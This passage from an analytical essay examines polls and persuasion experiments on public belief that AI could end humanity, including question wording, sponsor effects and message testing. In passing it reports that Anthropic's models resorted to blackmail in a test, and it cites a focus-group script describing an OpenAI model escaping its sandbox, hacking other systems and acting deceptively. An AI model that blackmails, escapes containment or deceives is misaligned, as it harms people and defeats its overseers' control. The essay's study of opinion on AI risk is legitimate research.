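Researchers could settle most of this with a fairly simple experiment. They could show the same video about AI risk to several randomly assigned groups, naming the sponsor at the start, at the end, in a news story a week later, or not at all. They could also vary whether the sponsor was a safety group or a technology company, then ask people how much they trusted the presenter, other science channels and the claim itself. Either side could afford the experiment, since both are spending millions on such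 messages.

### Does payment make an argument wrong?

Whether or not people do trust a paid speaker less, they can have good reason to, because payment can change how much they can learn from the speaker's choice of message. Suppose a viewer thinks the danger from AI is equally likely to be serious or slight. Suppose also that an independent presenter who studied the evidence would make an alarming video 80% of the time if the danger were serious and 20% of the time if it were slight. After seeing an alarming video, the viewer should raise their estimate of the chance of serious danger from 50% to 80%. If a sponsor had made sure that an alarming video would appear in either case, the viewer would learn nothing about the danger from seeing it and should keep the estimate at 50%.

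Real sponsors have less control than that. Sabine Hossenfelder turned down her offer, and when creators who would refuse to say something they thought was false accept an offer, that is still some evidence for what they say. Sponsorships fall somewhere between the two cases, and closer to the second if the sponsor wrote the script.

This calculation concerns only the fact that someone made the video. Viewers can assess the video's evidence and arguments separately. The rates at which Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail in a particular test are the same whether a safety group, a chip company or nobody paid the person reporting them. It is a bad argument to say that a claim is false because ControlAI funded the video making it, or that China is no threat because Andreessen Horowitz helped fund a message saying it is.

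The sponsor's identity is more useful for judging what a speaker chose to include. A paid presenter can say only true things and still leave out how an experiment was set up or that some experts disagree. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, point to substantial evidence that commercial sponsorship biases scientific research at every stage. Since sponsorship can bias research even when other experts check the methods, it can also bias a ten-minute video.

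Unpaid advocates can be biased too. Bero and Grundy describe a 2005 case in which a lifelong smoker had sued Imperial Tobacco. The Scottish judge ruled for the company and argued that its well-paid experts were less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side. That is a surprising view of a tobacco company's witnesses, but conviction can narrow a person's choice of evidence, as money does. Many people who warn about AI for free believe that everyone's life is at stake, and some who dismiss the warnings are just as sure that they are nonsense. A viewer who learns that ControlAI paid for a video has good reason to read the experts it left out, and may then conclude that the video was right.

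## How many people think AI could end humanity?

Nearly three quarters of Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Between a quarter and a half, depending on the poll, say AI is likely to end humanity, and only about one in six put it among the three most likely causes of extinction. Opinion shifted somewhat over the period of these polls, but question wording probably explains more of the variation. In April 2023 alone, the figure ranged from 4% to 46%, depending on the question.

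### Six recent polls

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), which asked about concern, reports the highest figure. A Politico poll in the same month asked about the size of the danger, and about two thirds of respondents saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Another September poll, in *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), asked about harm from AI models that act on their own.

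In the autumn of 2025, 53% of respondents to Yahoo/YouGov (2025) thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. A later poll by The Argument, an online magazine, found about half that share (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). YouGov (2025), which asked people to choose from a list of possible causes of extinction, found the lowest share. None of these polls' sponsors campaigns on AI.

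| Poll and sponsor | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, sponsored by the university | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
| Politico's poll, from Landymore | September 2026; more than 2,000 US adults | How great is the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | About two thirds "moderate" or higher, including 17% "almost certain"; 22% very small or none |
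| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026; Americans | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23 to 27 October 2025; 1,770 US adults | Is it likely that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% likely |
| YouGov | 14 to 16 August 2025; 1,128 adult US citizens | Which of these are "the most likely to cause human extinction"? Choose up to three. | 16% robots or AI; 55% nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid |

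The CBS News question is about AI harming people, which is broader than extinction. Landymore's headline calls the majority "terrified", but a person can think there is a moderate chance of disaster without being terrified.

### How the question changes the answer

Being concerned that AI will end humanity is different from expecting it to. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit close to the effective altruism movement, pointed out that people might be answering how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably be very concerned, because the outcome would be so terrible.

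The criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain much of YouGov's result. YouGov also asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, and 17% answered "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely", almost the same total as before. Many people may have used either question to express general unease about AI. Far fewer seemed to feel that unease day to day. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults that month and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects.

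Setting a date made a large difference. YouGov's question about likelihood had no time limit, so people could have been thinking of the distant future. Rethink Priorities asked about the next 10 years and the next 50. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The two organisations also used different samples and answer scales, but the gap between 9% and 22% comes from one poll. Such answers can be perfectly consistent. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% a year should put it at about 10% over 10 years and 39% over 50:

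1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10 and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

Over 200 years it would reach 87%. That person could call extinction unlikely, fairly likely or almost certain, depending on the deadline.

People also agree more readily that something is possible than that it is probable. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" covers mere possibilities, and a threat to survival need not succeed. A voter who gives AI a 5% chance of killing everyone could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and tell The Argument that extinction is not likely. The answers to Politico's poll are harder to interpret, because "moderate" might mean 10% to one person and 50% to another, and someone who is almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity may still doubt that it will.

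None of this fully explains why Yahoo and The Argument got such different results, since both asked whether the outcome was likely. The Argument polled only registered voters, but that seems unlikely to have halved the figure. The answer options may have mattered more, because offering "somewhat likely" makes it easier for doubtful people to say yes. Earlier questions in the polls may also have affected how people answered. A headline based on just one of these polls would make the figure seem more precise than it is.

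*US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and Moss, 2023) reports a June 2023 survey that asked the public whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement sounded reasonable, prominent people had signed it, and respondents saw no opposing statement. Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, especially on a subject they have hardly thought about. A follow-up study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, cautions that answers might reflect the statement's details more than people's views of AI risk. For example, someone might reject it just because they think nuclear war is a much bigger problem.

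Agreement falls a little when a poll question includes the opposing view. YouGov asked about a pause in some AI research in three ways and found 58% to 61% support. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter calling for the pause. Rethink Priorities found 51% support with a question that mentioned only "some" leaders and added that others disagreed. Even with that wording, twice as many people supported the pause as opposed it, so the support did not depend on a one-sided question.

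The number of options in a poll can affect how many people support a halt. In September 2026, 48% of respondents to a Politico poll agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing development outright. When Quinnipiac offered four options that month, only 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. The milder option seems to have drawn people away from a halt.

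Asking about AI alone also raises the figure, because people can express concern without comparing AI with other threats, as a list makes them do. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, someone who thought AI quite likely to kill everyone, but nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic even more likely to, would have left AI out. The 16% therefore measures how AI ranks among threats, not how many people fear it. When Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice in 2023, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. In the YouGov poll, 3% of respondents chose a zombie apocalypse, which gives an idea of how many answers are careless or joking.

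People may even be more concerned when a survey names AI than when it asks about technology in general. In early 2026, 41% of the 2,177 citizens in a YouGov survey were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That category includes nuclear weapons as well as AI, so the figure should be at least as high as the figure for AI alone. Yet it was lower than the 46% who were concerned about AI in 2023. The surveys were nearly three years apart, so this is only suggestive, but people often find a specific danger easier to imagine than a broad category that includes it.

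How pollsters describe AI also matters. A Monmouth University poll in January 2023 described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities put the share at 48%. Monmouth's description may have brought hostile robots to mind, though Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options, which left fewer people in the middle. Some researchers define the danger before asking about it. The questionnaire for a 2019 American survey, in GovAI's *Appendix B*, defined a "global risk" as one that could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Respondents could therefore see such a risk in AI without expecting extinction.

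People might also hide their real views for fear of seeming hysterical or naive. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. A few people may have hidden their own fears, or respondents may have overestimated other people's.

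### Do polls by advocates give different results?

Groups that want stricter AI rules also commission polls and use them to tell lawmakers what voters want. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) polled 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 for *AI Principles* (2026), and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,007 likely voters in June for *AI Toplines* (2026). FLI used the firm behind Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) for an earlier survey of 2,000 adults.

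Their methods are mostly ordinary. AIPI and FLI recruited people online and weighted the answers so that groups such as women and graduates counted in proportion to their numbers. YouGov does much the same for its media clients. Likely voters differ from adults as a whole, but politicians are most interested in their views. Bryson Gillette makes its survey look a little more precise than it was. Its margin of error of 2.2 points is the textbook figure for 2,000 randomly chosen people, before the increase that weighting normally causes. YouGov includes the effect of weighting and reports 3.8 points for its 1,128 respondents, instead of the textbook 2.9.

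A sponsor has more influence through choosing which questions to ask and which results to publicise. A group with a list of principles can ask voters about each one without mentioning any drawbacks. But surveys by groups close to the safety movement have not consistently exaggerated the public's fear of extinction. Rethink Priorities found less support for a pause than YouGov did, and deliberately asked about extinction in a way that produced less alarming answers. The Seismic Foundation's findings are also close to those of other researchers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI in both Seismic's survey and a 2023 British government survey.

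Seismic advises campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. A low ranking for extinction supports that advice, so Seismic has no interest in making fear of extinction look widespread, though other advocates on its side might.

Polls with no campaign behind them also find strong support for human control of AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 US adults told The Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. It would be much harder to find a majority that expects extinction soon.

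### Where extinction ranks among people's worries

People can hold an opinion about an issue but rarely think about it. Researchers call an issue's importance relative to other issues its salience. The Argument found that 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

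That leaves only about 2% of voters who both cared most about AI and called extinction likely. If so, most of the 6% who cared most about AI listed it because of other worries, perhaps about jobs. This estimate is rough because the shares are small and rounded, but it suggests that fear of extinction was not the main reason AI mattered to voters in early June.

When people compare dangers from AI, extinction usually comes well down the list. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better reasoning, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 concerns. Misinformation came top, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control and lost jobs. Superintelligence came 13th, just ahead of low-quality AI content and people's relationships with AI. But even superintelligence had an average score above "somewhat concerned", and many of the middle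 ranks were too close to separate reliably. People handing over more and more control to AI came seventh. This could also lead to an existential catastrophe, so looking only at the rank of "superintelligence" understates how many people worry about losing control.

Seismic's June 2025 survey likewise found that people saw AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction have not mobilised people: they avoid thinking about death, underestimate accelerating growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from research on other subjects. The theory has difficulty explaining fear of nuclear war, which also involves mass death but mobilised many people. Trippenbach and colleagues reply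 that people in 1983 could draw on images of Hiroshima and, in many cases, memories of the Second World War.

Public interest responds to events that people can picture. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero, but rose in August 2025, after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. Search figures measure worry imperfectly, since people don't look up everything that frightens them, but they show what people wanted to know more about without a pollster asking.

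A year later, loss of control ranked higher in some polls. In the October 2026 poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about as many people wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI as wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. One reason may be that respondents rated each goal separately, so they could give both top marks. But when Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, more still chose people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than autonomous AI (33%).

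In the November 2026 midterm elections, 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, as Gage reports. This figure isn't comparable with the 6% in June, because The Argument's poll counted AI only if it was one of a voter's top two issues, while voters in the exit poll could call many things a major factor. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which matter to people who have never thought about superintelligence. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres that day, and some of the 56% were probably thinking about a building site near their home and their electricity bill. The exit poll is good evidence that AI had become an election issue, but not that voters were trying to prevent extinction.

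### Expecting disaster and using a chatbot

Many Americans who think AI may destroy humanity also use it. In the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 58% had used a chatbot and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. These figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% of adults belong to both groups, and the true overlap is probably much larger. Only 11% of those who had used a chatbot, or about 6% of all adults, used one daily, so the totals alone do not prove that any daily users expected disaster. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 Americans, the most frequent users had very positive opinions of AI.

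People can use a chatbot and still expect AI to end humanity. One person who gives it up does almost nothing to stop a company from building superintelligence, but immediately loses a useful tool. People who worry about the climate take flights for much the same reason. Worried chatbot users also fear future systems rather than the chatbots they use now. In the Yahoo poll, 85% of users found chatbots helpful, and in June 2025 about three in ten Americans told YouGov that they had used AI to make sense of a complex topic or to amuse themselves. People can't learn much from these experiences about what a far more capable system might do.

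People also worry more about AI's effects on society than about its effects on themselves. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 62% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22% of workers were very or fairly worried about their own job. Clearer Thinking found that 55% of people were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults (2026) found a similar gap even when people were asked about others. Nearly 49% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 35% thought so for the average American.

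A worker may have good reason to think that their own job is safe even if AI threatens other jobs. The same reasoning doesn't work for extinction, which would include the person answering. If people still feel personally safe from it, they may be treating extinction as something that happens to "humanity" and not to their family. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until they see AI's effects in their own lives.

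Some of the belief that AI could end humanity is probably shallow. Rethink Priorities warned that polls on such a new subject may collect "pseudo-opinions" that people form only because someone asked. A respondent can call extinction "somewhat likely" in a few seconds and never think about it again. People can also distrust AI without fearing extinction. In a Civiqs poll, two thirds of Americans said they did not trust AI to be safe, but their main reasons were inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors and weak regulation.

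### Other countries

Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people with lower incomes worried more about its negative effects than men and richer people did. Roughly 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, but it ranked low among public problems, which suggests that Europeans also worry about AI but worry more about other things.

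Those results combine the five countries, so they can't show whether Poles, for example, worry more than Germans. All five are in Europe or North America. The survey did not cover India or China, which together have more than a third of the world's people and where the public may see AI quite differently. It also took place before the warnings from inside AI companies in September 2026, while the latest American polls took place after them.

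### Are the public more worried than AI researchers?

The views of the public and AI researchers on extinction are hard to compare because pollsters usually ask the public to choose a phrase, while surveys of researchers ask for a number. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. In Rethink Priorities' poll that year, most of the public thought extinction within 50 years was slightly likely at most. If people would call 5% "slightly likely", the typical researcher agreed with that majority. A minority in each group thought the risk was very high.

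YouGov's early 2026 survey asked people who have worked in technology the same question as everyone else, and 43% of them were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all respondents. That difference is too small to mean anything. Few of these people are likely to be AI researchers, but the result counts against the idea that only people who know nothing about technology are worried.

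The clearest comparison between the public and experts concerns human abilities, not survival. In July 2025 Elon University asked 1,005 adults questions it had already asked several hundred experts. According to Elon University's *Poll*, the public expected considerably worse effects on curiosity, creativity, decision-making and people's ability to examine their own thinking. The public was also more likely to answer "don't know". The university canvassed the experts rather than sampling them at random, so a different group might have been gloomier. People who expect AI to harm these abilities also do not necessarily expect it to end humanity.

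## What changes people's minds about AI risk in experiments?

Reading a few news headlines can make people somewhat more worried about extinction from AI, at least when researchers ask them straight afterwards. The headlines do not seem to make readers care less about AI's present harms. Newcomers to the subject change their minds most and experts hardly at all. How long these effects last is much less certain, because the evidence on that comes from studies of other topics.

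Survey experiments can test whether a message changes people's minds because researchers choose at random who sees it and who doesn't. The two groups start out alike on average, so any later difference too big for chance must come from the message. Polls can't show this, since people who watch videos about AI risk may have been worried before they clicked. Some well-known studies of AI risk messages also lack such a comparison group, and their results tend to look the most impressive.

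### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people in May (split equally between the United States and Britain), and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

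One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risk. Another group's headlines were about immediate harms, a third's were about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that they would all read alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Some also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

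The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. An average rise of 0.28 would result if 28 in every 100 readers moved up a point and the rest stayed put. On a ten-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31. That result is less reliable because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will look real by chance, though they adjusted their figures for this.

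If warnings of extinction distract people, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment and scale | Change after existential headlines | Clear after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
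| Their likelihood | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Their likelihood | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Their impact | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Their impact | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the May result for impact suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger June sample. A small distraction effect is still possible, but the only clear result in the table is in the opposite direction. Participants also continued to rate immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

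Dylan Baker complained that talk of extinction distracts the public and regulators, and these experiments address only the part about the public. Ordinary readers can evidently worry about both kinds of danger at once, and Hoes drew the same conclusion in a statement from the University of Zurich. But participants rated each danger separately, so they never had to give up concern about one to express concern about another. Regulators do have to choose, because a committee that devotes a hearing to extinction cannot use it to examine biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

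Critics who blame talk of extinction for such effects also need to show that it caused them. Some argue that the talk feeds hype and investment in AI, which then crowd out work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

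### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the audience answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for another 13 from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align with human goals because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

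Kestin and Soares asked attendees how likely extinction or severe disempowerment was, using a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. They told attendees to assume that companies would go on developing AI largely unimpeded, and gave them seven ranges to choose from. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match each person's first and second surveys for 89 of them. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each range.

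The jump in the median makes the change look bigger than it was, because a median can move up a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

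| How much people had heard about AI existential risk | Number | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. People who knew it well had not started with clearly higher estimates, so they still had room to move up. More likely, they had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. The table isn't evidence that the event reassured experts, because only two of them moved down. Attendees also rated their own familiarity after the event, and those whose views hadn't changed may have been more likely to say they already knew the subject.

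The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and more than half of those matched across the two surveys put the risk at 40% or higher before Soares spoke. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who would never go to such a talk. Self-selection could have made the change larger or smaller, since people who come to hear an argument may be unusually open to it, but those who already agree have less reason to change their minds. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because the talk did not impress them.

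Without a control group, it is hard to know what caused the change. If people had been answering carelessly the second time, about as many would have lowered their estimates as raised them, so something about the evening probably did raise the estimates. It could have been Soares's argument, the company of other worried people, or an hour spent thinking about extinction. Comparing the audience with similar people who heard a talk on another subject, or a critic of the book, would have helped to separate these explanations.

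Some attendees may also have wanted to please Soares, since they had just heard him speak and could easily guess which answer he hoped for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymity reduces that pressure but does not remove it. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk.

Attendees also became more confident, especially those who had heard only a little about the subject, whose confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but an hour with a fluent speaker can make newcomers more confident even if the speaker is wrong.

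### Experts and people who know about AI

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts and found that they hardly changed their ratings of statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Some read a text by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on why AI might not do what people want. Others read an essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, or a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. A comparison group read a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk.

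Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Of the 111 experts who started the survey, 87 got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. That is too few to reliably detect a shift as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found, so Field's result shows only that no text had a large effect.

The Harvard newcomers fit advocates' common assumption that people would worry more if they knew more, but knowing about AI in general doesn't seem to have the same effect. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that among 403 Americans, self-reported knowledge of AI did not predict worry. Someone can use AI at work for years without hearing why it might threaten humanity. Others know the argument but have different priorities. In the 2023 survey behind *Why some people disagree with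 the CAIS statement on AI*, 31.2% of respondents disagreed with the statement on extinction, and by far the most common reason was that other problems mattered more. Telling those people how capable AI will become does not answer their objection.

### Which messages appeal to people

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans one of four texts that took about three minutes to read. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. This is weak evidence for Wilson's conclusion that people's views are easy to change. The study had no control group, and participants judged for themselves how the text had changed them, which makes it easy to give the answer the researcher seems to want. Twenty of them were friends and relatives who had volunteered. In a Harvard study that asked people for an estimate before and after, only 33% raised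 their estimate after an hour.

Wilson's readers reacted most strongly to a story about people gradually losing control, and least to an explanation of how AI might take its goals too literally. About 25 people read each text, so that ranking could easily be due to chance.

In a larger comparison run by Seismic on 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They had written 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, followed by inequality, mental health and existential risk, which scored lowest overall.

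The result from Trippenbach and colleagues is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. In a forced choice, some theme has to come last even if every message has an effect. A person could find a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction, and still worry more about extinction after reading the second message. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure people's concern before and after they read the messages, so their test is better evidence of what appeals to people than of what changes their minds.

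The ranking also depends on how well each message was written. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore", pulled down the average for mental health. People picked the other two messages on that theme as best and worst about equally often. Messages about jobs ranked highest, but some of the people who picked them might never sign the petition. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

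### Who gives the warning

Liberals found warnings from the heads of AI companies fairly convincing, but conservatives were not persuaded, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious tests messages on focus groups whose members turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. In July 2026, it told separate groups of liberals and conservatives to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did.

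For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In its account, an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard about this, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible.

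A real event is probably more convincing than a famous person's opinion, but the test can't show by how much. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, and it also made other changes to the script between rounds that might have helped. The revised script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing.

The July groups also supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners may not need to convince voters that AI could kill everyone before asking them to support safety rules. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

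Engagious also tested an optimistic script for the other side, and people did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy. The industry might have written a better script, but its audience would still be suspicious. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 26% of Americans trusted government and technology leaders who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses, and 67% distrusted them. This is poll data, and it groups politicians with executives, so it doesn't show how people would react to a particular company's message.

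### Videos, and messages that work but aren't true

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, has also tested more than 1,000 short videos in surveys and measured how each affected support for the party. Videos that attacked big companies over AI and promised to protect workers raised support more than videos on other topics. These experiments show that a video about AI can affect support for a party, but they don't show whether it makes people more worried about losing control of AI.

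One of the scripts says that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the figure "has no credible empirical basis" and that Blue Rose is measuring how well a false claim wins votes. The objection matters for message testing in general, because a campaign that picks the most persuasive message may pick an exaggeration.

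Video isn't always more powerful than text, though many advocates assume it is. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment, compared an AI-generated video with a short text, a long text and a long text with pictures, all on a subject in international relations. The video did not produce the strongest emotional reactions, contrary to the researchers' expectations. A cheap AI video is a poor substitute for a documentary by AI in Context, so the result is better evidence about the medium than about well-made films.

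### How large are these effects?

Political advertising is a useful comparison. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published 59 randomised experiments that tested 49 advertisements on about 34,000 Americans, mostly during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, seeing an advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and how they intended to vote by less than one percentage point. These effects varied little with the message, the sender or the viewer.

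Hoes and Gilardi's headlines had about five times as large an effect on perceived danger as the 2016 campaign advertisements had on opinions of the candidates. One reason may be that few Americans in 2016 had much left to learn about Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, whereas many people in 2024 had hardly thought about extinction from AI. The question also closely matched the headlines, since people read five times that AI might cause a catastrophe and then rated whether it could. A fairer comparison with a campaign advertisement would measure an opinion less directly tied to the message, such as support for a ban on superintelligence.

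*On or off topic?* cites research by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman that found campaign messages have very little effect on election results, and sometimes none, because voters have already heard so many arguments by election day. If the same applies to AI, warnings will persuade people less as the subject becomes more familiar. The difference between newcomers and experts at Harvard fits this. Hoes and Gilardi collected their data two years before AI became an issue in the midterm elections, so the same headlines might well have less effect today.

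### What is left after a few weeks

The effects of persuasion usually fade as people forget the argument, hear other views and drift back towards what they thought before. Some of the immediate effect may not be a change of mind, because a danger that someone has just read about is easy to recall when a researcher asks about it.

*Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence* reports a small study in which 40 people read challenges to their beliefs while in a brain scanner. The strength of their non-political beliefs fell by 1.28 points and that of their political beliefs by 0.31. When 34 of them answered again about seven weeks later, their non-political beliefs were still 0.75 points weaker than at the start and their political beliefs 0.20 points weaker, so roughly 60% of the change remained. At that rate, the 0.28 points from the February headlines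 would shrink to about 0.17. But looking at headlines takes less concentration than reading challenges in a scanner, so people probably forget headlines faster.

Advertisements can also have lasting effects. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* followed up three sets of climate messages 6, 80, 154 and 229 days after their launch. Two of the three still showed clear effects. In one, people who got the messages had more than twice the odds of holding an accurate belief about the speed of climate change. The third may have failed because the researchers worded their question badly. These were quasi-experiments, which provide weaker evidence than fully randomised experiments. The audience was also people who don't read the news, who may hear fewer rebuttals, and that would help a message's effects last.

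People who hear about AI risk also hear replies, and the industry pays for some of them. The closest parallel is *Competing with big business*, an experiment on alcohol and sugary drinks. Participants first read either a message in favour of stricter rules or an unrelated control message. About two weeks later, they saw an industry message against the rules. Average support for the rules fell from 4.87 to 3.79 points, with a drop of about a point in every group. People whose first message had included an inoculation, which prepared them for the industry's arguments, ended up about 0.3 points above the control group. The reply therefore seems to have had a much larger effect than the original message, though part of the fall could have come from the passing of time, because everyone read the reply.

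### Outside the experiment

Researchers can make people read a message, but YouTube viewers choose what to watch, and many who choose a video about extinction are already worried or at least curious. The people who are easiest to persuade in an experiment may never click on it. Viewers may also learn from a label that an advocacy group paid for the video, which probably reduces their trust a little. Most experiments leave this label out.

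Reach therefore matters as much as persuasion. Suppose a message raises concern by 0.28 points among those who see it, one adult in ten sees it, and 60% of the effect lasts. The average for the whole population then rises by

0.28 × 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.017 points,

which no ordinary poll could detect. The true figure could be higher if viewers persuade their friends, or lower if they were convinced already.

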